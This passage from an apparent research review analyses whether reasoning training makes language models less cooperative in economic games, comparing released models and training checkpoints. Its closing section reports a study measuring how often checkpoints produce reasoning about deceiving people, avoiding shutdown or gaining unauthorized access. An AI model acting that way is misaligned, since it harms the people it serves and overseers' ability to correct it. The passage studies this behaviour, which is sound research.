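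The order of the options may have exaggerated some of these gaps. Contributing was always Option A and keeping was always Option B, and language models sometimes favour an answer because of its position. Li and Shirado acknowledge this limitation. If models without reasoning tend to pick the first option and reasoning weakens that tendency, reasoning will appear to make them selfish. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the most suspicious case, because it chose Option A at least 96 times out of 100 in all four games with two options, whether A meant sharing points or punishing somebody. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* used neutral letters for the options and shuffled their order. In that paper's cooperation games, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in only 12.8% of first rounds, before its partner had done anything.

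The order of the options can't explain all of the results. The dictator game has no options to put in order, and gifts still fell in all five model families. GPT-4o also chose Option A only 13 times when that option meant punishing a partner.

### Punishment and mixed groups

The results were less consistent in the punishment games. The ultimatum game figures are the smallest offers a model would accept, and the percentages show how often a model gave up some of its own points to punish someone.

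| Ordinary → reasoning | Smallest acceptable offer out of 100 | Punished a partner | Punished as an onlooker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10 → 7 | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9 → 8 | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10 → 22 | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20 → 22 | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 28 → 21 | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

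Each of the five reasoning versions punished an ungenerous partner less often than its counterpart without reasoning. As onlookers, three punished less and two slightly more. DeepSeek-R1's choices are hard to explain as simply maximising its own points. It never contributed in the public goods game, but it paid to punish as an onlooker in all 100 trials and refused offers that DeepSeek-V3 would have accepted. The prompt left open whether the players would meet again, so DeepSeek-R1 may have been protecting itself, but the prospect of meeting again also gave it a reason to contribute.

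Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four for ten rounds, with 100 runs of each mixture. Each contribution added 100 points to a group's total, so a group could gain at most 4,000 points from its 40 decisions. Groups of four GPT-4o models gained 3,932 points on average, so they contributed about 98% of the time. Groups of four o1 models gained 740 on average, contributing about 19% of the time.

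In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners in the early rounds by free-riding on their contributions. GPT-4o then contributed less, and its contributions fell more steeply in groups with more copies of o1. o1 contributed somewhat more when it played with GPT-4o, but not enough to offset GPT-4o's decline. In groups with two of each model, the cooperation rate started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. A group's total gain fell with every additional copy of o1.

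### A longer game with a choice of group

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted their 15-round public goods game from an earlier experiment with people. In each round, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. The experimenters multiplied each group's pool by 1.6. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

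If all seven players join the same group, the return per contributed unit is 1.6/7, or about 0.23. Without rewards or punishments, a player should contribute only if it values another player's token more than about 0.56 times as much as its own. The threshold in Li and Shirado's game was 1/3, so contributing in this game takes more concern for others.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Decisions to give 5 or less | Choices of the group with sanctions | Pattern over time |
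|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | Fixed |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | Fixed |
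| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | Increasingly uncooperative |

All four ordinary models contributed more on average than any reasoning model. People in the original experiment contributed an average of 18.3 tokens, close to Llama 3.3's average. But people punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite.

The reasoning models failed in different ways. Contributions by o1-mini collapsed towards zero. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini gave about half its tokens each round whatever the others did, which is closer to following a fixed rule than to free-riding. The "unstable" pattern is less certain, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning. In its high-reasoning run, o3-mini earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody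 had contributed, because punishment used up more tokens than cooperation gained.

DeepSeek-V3 was among the reliable cooperators here, although it rarely cooperated in Li and Shirado's games. Its behaviour in the two experiments may be consistent, because repetition and the threat of punishment both give a selfish player reasons to contribute. Still, the difference means that one kind of game is not enough to classify models as cooperative or uncooperative.

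Another limitation is that every reasoning model in the sample came from OpenAI. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini provide a comparison within that company, but any habit peculiar to OpenAI's reasoning models would look like a general effect of reasoning. The main patterns held when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and tried a prompt written as a story. However, they ran these checks on Llama 3.3 and o1-mini, the two models at the extremes, whose results were least likely to reverse.

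When GPT-4o sorted the models' explanations into categories, o1-mini appealed to Nash equilibrium strategy 32 percentage points more often than the increasingly cooperative models did. Similar language appears even in a task where helping costs nothing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". The task had no market, but o3 and GPT-5-mini described their exchanges as trades. They seem to have treated the task as competitive when nothing in it called for that. Models can also do badly in such tasks by making mistakes, as GPT-4.1-mini did, even though it almost never withheld help outright.

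### More deliberation without more training

To study the effect of deliberation alone, Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o, with no further training, to list a set number of reasoning steps before it answered. It cooperated in the public goods game 96% of the time with one step, roughly 40% with five or six, and 33% with fifteen.

We can set these results beside those for o1, which always reasons before it answers:

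| Model | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 33% with fifteen steps |
| o1 | Not possible | 20% |

Deliberation alone lowered GPT-4o's rate by 63 points, leaving a gap of 13 points between GPT-4o and o1, with a margin of error of about 12. If fifteen listed steps are a fair match for o1's own reasoning, formal training and all other differences between the two models together account for between almost zero and about 25 points. That assumption is questionable, because o1's reasoning is longer and OpenAI trained the model to do it well.

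The request for steps may also have led GPT-4o to treat the game as an exercise, in addition to lengthening its reasoning. The prompt required a numbered list followed by a conclusion, much like a worked exam answer. Consistent with this, in one five-step example GPT-4o began by clarifying the objective and ended by "maximizing self-interest", although the prompt had not stated any objective. A useful control would ask for fifteen steps on a different aspect of the game, such as how each player might feel about the outcome.

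In another test, Li and Shirado showed GPT-4o its first answer and let it revise. Cooperation again fell to around 40%. But a request to reconsider can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and since nearly all the first answers were to contribute, almost any change would lower the rate. To tell whether the drop came from reflection or from a tendency to switch answers, researchers would also need to measure how often GPT-4o revises an initial decision not to contribute.

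Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B allow a more natural test because users can switch their thinking mode on and off. Both settings have the same training, so comparing them measures the effect of deliberation but does not directly test the effect of RLVR. In the public goods game, Claude dropped 6 points with thinking switched on, and Qwen dropped 64.

With thinking off, Claude contributed 99% of the time, and both Claude and Qwen cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma. Any formal training these two models had received had not left them unwilling to cooperate when they answered directly. Later preference training might have repaired some damage, but these results fit better with an effect that appears while the model reasons than with a general loss of concern for others.

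### Do people give more when they hurry?

Li and Shirado took part of their title from Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), who argued in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. In a public goods game, people who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more than people who had to wait.

Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) organised a replication in 21 laboratories. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* reports that the laboratories could not reproduce the result, individually or together, in an analysis that included everyone assigned to each condition.

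Leaving out people who miss the deadline can distort the measured cooperation rate. Suppose 100 people have to hurry and 50 of them contribute, as they would have without a time limit. If 40 people answer late and 30 of them keep their money, the 60 who answer on time include 40 contributors. A researcher who drops the late answers will report a cooperation rate of 67% instead of 50%, although hurrying changed nobody's choice. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* notes that the main analysis of an earlier experiment on framing dropped late answers.

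Other experiments have had mixed results. *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes a meta-analysis by Rand that covered 27 tests of time limits. Independent groups had run 12 of them, and none of the 12 found that time pressure increased cooperation. The paper's own experiment did find an increase, which it describes as the first such result from an independent group. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, the time limit covered reading the instructions as well as choosing, and this extreme pressure made people cooperate less.

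Human evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that deliberation makes players selfish. It doesn't undermine the GPT-4o result either, because the two interventions are so different. A deadline can leave people too little time to understand the payoffs, while GPT-4o was given the full rules in every condition.

### Thinking switched on and off in newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, published in 2026, reports different effects of deliberation. It compares two models with thinking off and on across ten cooperation games, most of them ten rounds long. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time with thinking off and 39.3% with it on, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% and 26.5% of the time. If the trials were independent, these data rule out falls in cooperation of more than about 6 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1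 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%, which reverses the order that Li and Shirado found.

This may be partly because the models often reasoned in their visible answers, so they still deliberated with the separate thinking mode switched off. The games also reward different behaviour. In the study's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. One of the programmed opponents starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move. Over ten rounds against it, a player earns 14 points by always defecting, 30 by always cooperating, and 32 by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. A selfish player who calculates well would therefore cooperate with this opponent in nine of the ten rounds.

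The last round is a better test of whether a model gives weight to its partner's points, and the differences between models in that round don't match their reasoning modes. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 47% to 1.5% over the same two rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten.

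Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, switched reasoning on and off in a task that poses a choice related to social dilemmas, though it isn't one itself. A model drives a tractor to bring in a harvest. When an animal blocks the route, the model can drive over it without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually uses 2 extra units. One version of the instructions said the team would be scored partly on moral conduct, without defining it, and the other did not mention morality.

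| Model and instructions | Drove over the animal, reasoning off | Drove over the animal, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, morality scored | 94.3% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, morality not mentioned | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, morality scored | 60.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, morality not mentioned | 98.3% | 91.0% |

Reasoning made both models far more considerate when the instructions mentioned morality. When they didn't, it made little difference, although harm rates were already so high with reasoning off that reasoning could hardly have raised them. The amount of reasoning mattered in some models but not others. When morality was scored, the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over fell from 20% at its lowest reasoning setting to 10% at its highest, while Claude Opus 4.8's share was 0.6% at every setting.

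These results suggest that reasoning helps a model pursue whatever goal it finds in the prompt. With reasoning on, Haiku concluded from the scored criterion that a moral agent would spend fuel to spare the animal. In Li and Shirado's games, the prompt stated no goal, and GPT-4o chose its own in the five-step example. If this explanation is right, longer reasoning should increase contributions in a public goods game when the prompt asks for the largest group total. The *HarvestBench* results can't settle whether the explanation is right, because the models may have spared animals to improve their score.

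### Whether the gap persists

The gap that Li and Shirado found does not appear in the average cooperation of newer models in repeated games. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older models that answer directly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, presented as an investment game, against a partner that followed a programmed strategy. Average cooperation ranged from 42.9% (GPT-4o) to 56.8% (Claude 3.5) among the older models, and from 52.3% to 56.7% among the newer ones.

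The models had similar averages but responded differently to their partners. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one. The averages also don't show when a model cooperated. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and, when that was bad, on the partner's facial expression.

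De Melo and colleagues also tested understanding with a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for the player whatever the partner does. The older models had answered every question in a comprehension quiz correctly but cooperated only about 60% of the time in this game. The newer models always cooperated, and they still outperformed the older ones when the researchers reduced their thinking, which suggests that training had improved their understanding. At least some of the older models' choices in the prisoner's dilemma may therefore have been mistakes, and comparing them with newer models will mix changes in competence with changes in generosity.

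Models appear to cooperate much less in games played only once. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in a standard prisoner's dilemma, and all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time. This fits the pattern from 2025, except that uncooperative play is now the norm. When the researchers told the models how similar their partner was to them, six models switched from always defecting to always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity.

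A selfish player could also defect against a stranger but cooperate with a similar partner. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, suppose the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability s. Giving earns 200s points on average, and keeping earns 100s + 300(1 − s). A player who treats its own choice as evidence of the partner's choice can therefore expect to earn more by giving when s is above 75%. Higher reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to this kind of formal calculation. The models may therefore cooperate with a similar partner for the same reason they defect against a stranger, which is to earn more points.

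It would be unwise to extend any of these results to the next release, because cooperation rates have changed substantially between releases from the same company. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% cooperation for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. Both companies made reasoning a larger part of their models over this period. If formal training were the main influence on cooperation, we would expect both series to move in the same direction.

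### What else differs between two products

Li and Shirado assume that models from the same family have similar base training data and architecture, so that reasoning is the main difference between them. They chose pairs with close release dates to make this more plausible. But GPT-4o and o1 came out about seven months apart, and OpenAI could have changed the example answers, the preference judgements or the safety training in that time. Any of these could affect a model's willingness to share. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their two groups also differ in training data, preference training, scale and safety tuning. They recommend switching extended thinking on and off in a single checkpoint.

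The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones explained theirs only in a separate set of runs, because asking for an explanation can change behaviour. The newer models might therefore have played differently without that request.

The label "reasoning model" also doesn't reliably indicate how much a model reasons in an experiment, and researchers apply it inconsistently. Brazilek and colleagues set all their reasoning models to medium effort and found that the amount of reasoning ranged from 2 to 1,720 word fragments per decision. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* lists GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Pro as non-thinking models, although other researchers treat GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 as reasoning models. This disagreement weakens the paper's finding that a model's company predicts cooperation better than its reasoning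 capability does.

Changing the wording or the game can matter as much as changing the model. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026) when it answered without written reasoning, but it cooperated only 19.9% of the time across the ten games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. DeepSeek-R1 gave away 28 points out of 100 in Li and Shirado's dictator game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that R1 gave almost nothing when they adapted instructions written to encourage low offers. That difference is larger than the 21-point gap between R1 and DeepSeek-V3.

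Ordinary models, such as Olmo 3's Instruct version, have often been trained on formal problem solving too, though companies rarely disclose how much. If both models in a pair have had this training, the difference between them reflects more training versus less, and could understate the full effect.

The comparisons do support a narrower claim about products. Someone who replaced GPT-4o with o1 in a one-round public goods game, using Li and Shirado's prompt, would have seen far fewer contributions, whether the cause was o1's weights or its reasoning before answering. The cause matters, however, for measuring the effect of formal training. If RLVR trains a model to deliberate at length, and deliberation leads it to keep its points, some of the 76-point gap is a real effect of the training. Comparing the models at equal lengths of reasoning would remove that part, while comparing them as released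 mixes it with the effects of every other change OpenAI made.

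## One model followed through its training stages

Comparing checkpoints of one model avoids many of the problems with comparing released products. The checkpoints share their pretraining and architecture, and each differs from the one before it by a known stage of training.

Liu and colleagues followed seven model lineages whose developers had released the weights. They took three checkpoints from each lineage: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and a later version after preference training or reinforcement learning. The 21 checkpoints are small by current standards, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

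### Two hundred rounds against copies of itself

Each checkpoint played seven games under 84 combinations of payoffs. Three were the public goods game, the volunteer's dilemma and the assurance game. The fourth was a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can give up points so that the other two gain some. The fifth was a resource game like the shared fishing ground. In one version, each player earns 3.3 points if all three hold back and 2.7 if all three take more, but an individual always earns more by taking more, whatever the others do. The sixth was a trust game with one investor and two trustees. The seventh was the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense. Liu and colleagues left this game out of the average cooperation rates because it has up to 64 possible answers.

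In one-shot play, each checkpoint made a single decision 20 times per combination of payoffs, with no mention of other rounds. In repeated play, copies of the same checkpoint played five games of 200 rounds with each other. The prompt included a stated 99% chance of another round, an instruction to aim for long-run points, and a record of either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The model wrote a rationale before each choice.

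Showing the longer record lowered cooperation, and it did so far more after SFT than before:

| Stage | Average change with 40 rounds visible instead of 2 | Lineages in which cooperation fell |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −1.2 points | 2 of 7 |
| After SFT | −8.1 points | 7 of 7 |
| After later training | −10.9 points | 7 of 7 |

About 70% of the extra sensitivity to history was already present after SFT, before any preference training or reinforcement. The 95% interval for the SFT step, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from almost zero to about 14 points. The later step added 2.8 points, with an interval from a further fall of 7 to a rise of 1. Seven lineages are too few to say more. The early change could still have come from formal training, since the example answers used in SFT can include plenty of mathematics and code. The examples for Nemotron-Cascade,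 a lineage from the chip company NVIDIA, covered reasoning and coding as well as general conversation.

### The memory curse and written reasoning

The idea that a longer record harms cooperation comes from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. *The Memory Curse* tested seven released models in four games for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. In 10 of the 28 model-game pairings, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher at every history length they classified. In the other 18 it declined, sometimes steeply. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time with two past rounds visible and 21% with eighty.

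The content of the record seems to matter more than its length. In the trust game, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, even though the prompt still covered 80 rounds. With a window that long, an early defection stays in the prompt for the next 80 rounds, whereas a short window soon drops it.

Written reasoning often made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave only its decision and 6.9% when it reasoned first. This is an extreme case, because the researchers highlighted the game in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation the most. But in the public goods game, also with 80 rounds visible, Gemma 3 12B contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

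Without visible history, the setup is closer to a game played once. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models then cooperated less when they reasoned, averaging 43% instead of 97%. When they could see 80 rounds of history, five of the seven cooperated practically every time, with or without reasoning. Reasoning therefore reduced cooperation in this game when the model had no record of a partner's cooperation. Some of the 97% may reflect a habit of choosing the first label, A0, which always marked the cooperative option. But this habit can't hold in every game, because the same models chose A0 less than 10% of the time in the trust game without reasoning or history.

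The researchers also trained one of the models, Mistral 7B, to imitate reasoning about the public goods game that looked ahead to later rounds. With 80 rounds visible, its contribution rate rose from 50% to almost 100%, and its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35% to 100%. However, 98% of the training examples ended in a contribution, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. Its score on the GSM8K word problems also rose slightly, so better arithmetic and more cooperation are compatible in at least this one model.

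### Base models that give the same answer whatever the payoffs

Liu and colleagues also found that the trained checkpoints cooperated less than the base models on average. These are the rates with 40 rounds visible, averaged over the seven lineages and over the payoffs:

| Game | Base model | After SFT | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Resource game | 65% | 31% | 23% |
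| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance game | 87% | 76% | 78% |

In the public goods game, the base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 contributed between 98% and 100% of the time, whether each contributed unit returned 0.8 or only 0.4. The base model behind Zephyr contributed about 48% of the time at every return, which is close to what random choice would produce. A player who cared about others, or about itself, would be expected to react when the net loss on each contributed unit tripled from 0.2 to 0.6. These individual lineages therefore don't support the conclusion that models start out generous and that training makes them selfish.

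The SmolLM2 base model contributed almost 100% of the time in the public goods game, but its average claim in the traveler's dilemma was only about 4% of the way from the lowest to the highest. A preference for one answer label would explain this better than generosity. *The Memory Curse* labeled the cooperative action A0 in every two-option game, but in the traveler's dilemma A0 was the lowest and least cooperative claim. If the later study kept that order, a model that always picked A0 would contribute every time in the public goods game and make the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. Liu and colleagues do not report rotating the labels, which would have shown whether label preference caused the pattern.

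The entire average fall in the public goods game comes from the three base models near 100%, whose rates dropped by 61 to 63 points after SFT. In the other four lineages, the average rate rose by 11 points. Nemotron-Cascade's rate rose from 16% to 53%, while Olmo 3's was below 10% both before and after. A habit of choosing one label also hides any response to history, so some of the increase in sensitivity after SFT may come from models starting to use the record at all. Without those three lineages, the extra decline after SFT is 4.6 points instead of 6.9, and three of the remaining four lineages show it.

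Base models do resemble people in some respects, though. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict the individual choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted them better than the models trained from them in almost every comparison. On average, predictions were worse by 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Most of the shift away from human behaviour therefore occurs without specialised reasoning training, although many instruction-following models have also been trained on mathematics. The experiments cover much more than social dilemmas, so these figures don't show whether the models became less generous.

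### Mathematics and code training in Nemotron-Cascade

Most of the seven lineages can't be used to measure the effect of formal training, because in five of them the last checkpoint tested came from the preference training stage. These five include the two best-documented lineages, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, so the comparison leaves out the RLVR stage that came next for both.

Nemotron-Cascade is much more useful because NVIDIA trained it on one kind of task at a time and released a checkpoint after each. After SFT and RLHF came reinforcement learning on following precise instructions, then on mathematics, then on code, and finally on repairing software. The mathematics and code stages used the usual RLVR rewards. For software repair, the reward depended on how the proposed fix compared with a reference fix, without running either. Liu and colleagues tested every checkpoint on the same five games,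 leaving out the trust game and the traveler's dilemma:

| Checkpoint after | One-shot | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (base model) | 55.4% | 53.8% | 46.0% |
| SFT | 39.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| RLHF | 55.9% | 58.3% | 38.6% |
| Instruction-following | 67.1% | 64.5% | 53.1% |
| Mathematics | 65.8% | 65.3% | 54.2% |
| Code | 61.4% | 60.6% | 53.4% |
| Software repair | 62.4% | 62.1% | 52.0% |

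Training on mathematics lowered one-shot cooperation by 1.3 points. If the 20 repetitions were independent, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 0.7. Training on code lowered it by 4.4 points, with an interval from a fall of about 3 points to a fall of about 6, so this drop is unlikely to be chance variation in the model's answers. The three formal stages together lowered one-shot cooperation by 4.7 points. With 40 rounds visible, the total fall was 1.1 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 5.5 points to a rise of 3.3.

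These effects are much smaller than the 76-point gap between GPT-4o and o1, and smaller than those of other stages in the same lineage. Training on precise instructions raised one-shot cooperation by 11 points, even though its rewards, like those for algebra, were unrelated to sharing. After its mathematics and code training, the final model still cooperated more than it had after RLHF, in one-shot play and in both kinds of repeated play.

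The fall in cooperation after code training may be a partial return to earlier behaviour. Instruction training had made the model more cooperative and less responsive to the payoffs. With 40 rounds visible, cooperation after RLHF was 12.6 points lower under the least favourable payoffs than under the most favourable, but after instruction training it was only 0.8 points lower. By the end of the formal stages, the difference was back to 12.8 points. The model may have learned to calculate payoffs better or to act on them more consistently, or it may have gradually lost what instruction training had taught it. The one-shot results favour neither explanation, because responsiveness to payoffs barely changed in those games.

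### Mathematics training in DeepSeekMath

DeepSeekMath, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a model built for mathematics. Its last stage was reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, and cooperation fell sharply. The table gives its rates with 40 rounds visible, averaged over the payoffs:

| Game | Base model | After SFT | After mathematical reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 99% | 36% | 4% |
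| Resource game | 91% | 59% | 22% |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 97% | 41% | 14% |
| Assurance game | 99% | 82% | 75% |

The average over these five games fell by almost 22 points during the last stage, compared with 1 point for the three formal stages of Nemotron-Cascade. In the public goods game, it dropped from 36% to 4%. Repeated runs of that game gave similar results, so random variation in the model's answers can't explain the drop.

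Learning to play the Nash equilibrium could explain the trained model's behavior in some of the games, but not in the volunteer's dilemma. Contributions collapsed where keeping pays more in any single round, and they held up in the assurance game, where everyone joining is an equilibrium. When volunteering cost only an eighth of the benefit in the volunteer's dilemma, however, the model volunteered just 16.5% of the time. With three players, that averages about 0.5 volunteers per round, so at least half of the rounds had none and everybody got zero. Any player could have earned seven eighths of the benefit in those rounds by volunteering, so a self-interested player who saw this happen repeatedly would volunteer much more often.

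All of these results could be explained if each player tends to copy what the others have recently done. A group in which most players join would then keep joining, and a group in which few volunteer would stop volunteering, even though stopping hurts everyone. This is only a conjecture from the averages, but one could test it by reading the rationales that the model wrote before each choice.

### One-shot play and feedback between copies

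The collapse in the public goods game seems to need repetition. Liu and colleagues don't give DeepSeekMath's one-shot rates separately, but their averages set a limit. Across the seven lineages, one-shot contributions rose by 8.6 points between SFT and the later checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Among seven numbers, none can be more than 6/√7, or about 2.27, standard deviations from the average. The change for DeepSeekMath therefore can't have been lower than

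8.6 − 2.27 × 6.8 ≈ −7 points.

Its one-shot rate fell by at most 7 points and may have risen, whereas its rate in repeated play fell by 32.

In self-play, feedback can turn a small change in a model's tendency to contribute into a large change in the group's contribution rate. Suppose a player's chance of contributing is a starting value c plus 0.8 (an invented figure) times the share of its partners who contributed in the last round. When all players are copies, the contribution rate p settles where p = c + 0.8p, which gives p = 5c. A c of 7.2% produces a long-run rate of 36% and a c of 0.8% produces one of 4%, so training that lowered c by 6.4 points would lower the group's rate by 32 points. Self-play exaggerates differences between checkpoints because each new checkpoint's partners have changed in the same way.

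Unlike the one-shot prompt, the repeated-game prompt also included a goal and a promise of further rounds, so the instructions might have caused the collapse instead. Liu and colleagues first gave every checkpoint the same invented records and varied only the instructions. Public goods contributions changed by just half a point on average when the prompt announced a final round instead of giving a 99% chance of another round and a goal of long-run points. They then showed or hid records from real games. When the prompt included the promise of more rounds, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points after SFT and 22 points after later training.

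Showing the records also lowered contributions in a final round, by 16 and 12 points respectively. A purely selfish player would ignore them, since keeping earns more than contributing whatever anyone did before. The models may put less weight on the payoffs of partners who have free-ridden, or they may be continuing the pattern in the prompt. These figures are averages over lineages that differ widely, so DeepSeekMath's response could be different.

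A longer history explains only a small part of DeepSeekMath's decline in cooperation. Showing the model 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered its cooperation across six games by 5.6 points after SFT and by 9.7 points after reinforcement learning on math. The longer history therefore accounts for about 4 points of the gap between the two checkpoints, so most of the gap must already exist when the model sees only the last two rounds.

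### Why the two lineages might differ

DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade both played against copies of themselves, so feedback alone can't explain why DeepSeekMath changed so much and Nemotron-Cascade so little. Nemotron-Cascade's fall was 4.7 points in one-shot games but only 1.1 points in long repeated games.

The training that came before the mathematics is a more promising explanation. Nemotron-Cascade had already learned general conversation and some formal reasoning through SFT, and had been through RLHF and instruction training, so it had several ways of responding to a story about three players and a pool. DeepSeekMath went from imitating worked solutions to reinforcement learning on mathematics, with no preference training in between. A model trained this narrowly might well treat every prompt with numbers in it as a problem to solve. If DeepSeekMath did so in the volunteer's dilemma,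 its play suggests that it reached the wrong solution.

DeepSeekMath had no preference training, so the drop can't be due to the loss of habits learned that way. Any general willingness to share that the model lost must have come from its pretraining or the example answers it was trained on.

Size is an unlikely cause, since the models have 7 and 8 billion parameters. Age may matter more, because DeepSeekMath dates from early 2024 and Nemotron-Cascade from late 2025, and the newer lineage started from a stronger base model, Qwen3-8B. That base model contributed only 16% of the time in the public goods game with 40 rounds visible but almost always cooperated in the assurance game, so it seems to have already distinguished between the games. The DeepSeekMath base model cooperated at least 83% of the time under every set of payoffs in the table above, which left much more indiscriminate cooperation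 for later training to remove.

Large changes also occur without mathematical reinforcement learning. Zephyr's public goods rate with 40 rounds visible rose from 54% after SFT to 89% after DPO, a change as large as DeepSeekMath's 32-point drop. But in the three-player prisoner's dilemma, which has the same basic conflict, Zephyr's rate fell from 27% to 15%. Since one stage of ordinary preference training can shift rates this much, and in opposite directions in two similar games, a drop in one game in one lineage is weak evidence that mathematical training has a general effect.

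It is unclear whether either result applies to current models. *CoopEval*, a 2026 comparison of ways to sustain cooperation, found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Further training on mathematics can't reduce cooperation in a model that already defects every time. Small and older checkpoints can still show a drop, but their behavior may have little in common with that of current frontier models.

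### Power-seeking and reward-seeking between checkpoints

Both lineages provide one checkpoint per stage, which could hide large changes in behavior within a stage. The Olmo 3 study of power-seeking mentioned earlier shows how large these changes can be. Alparslan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Think model the same 76 tasks at 16 checkpoints. In each task, the model acts as an assistant with a goal, such as making a climate conference succeed, and has an opportunity to deceive people, avoid shutdown or gain unauthorized access. GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained power-seeking reasoning.

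| Checkpoint | Answers with power-seeking reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2% to 31.6% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% |

Comparing the SFT checkpoint with step 200 shows a rise of 21 points, but comparing it with the final model shows a fall of 13. More than half of the rise came with DPO, before RLVR began, so a researcher who made the usual comparison of SFT with the end of training would also attribute part of the change to the wrong stage. The peak is less certain than the later decline because it is the highest of many noisy measurements, and a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak. If both judges flagged a similar share of answers, they would agree about half the time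 by chance.

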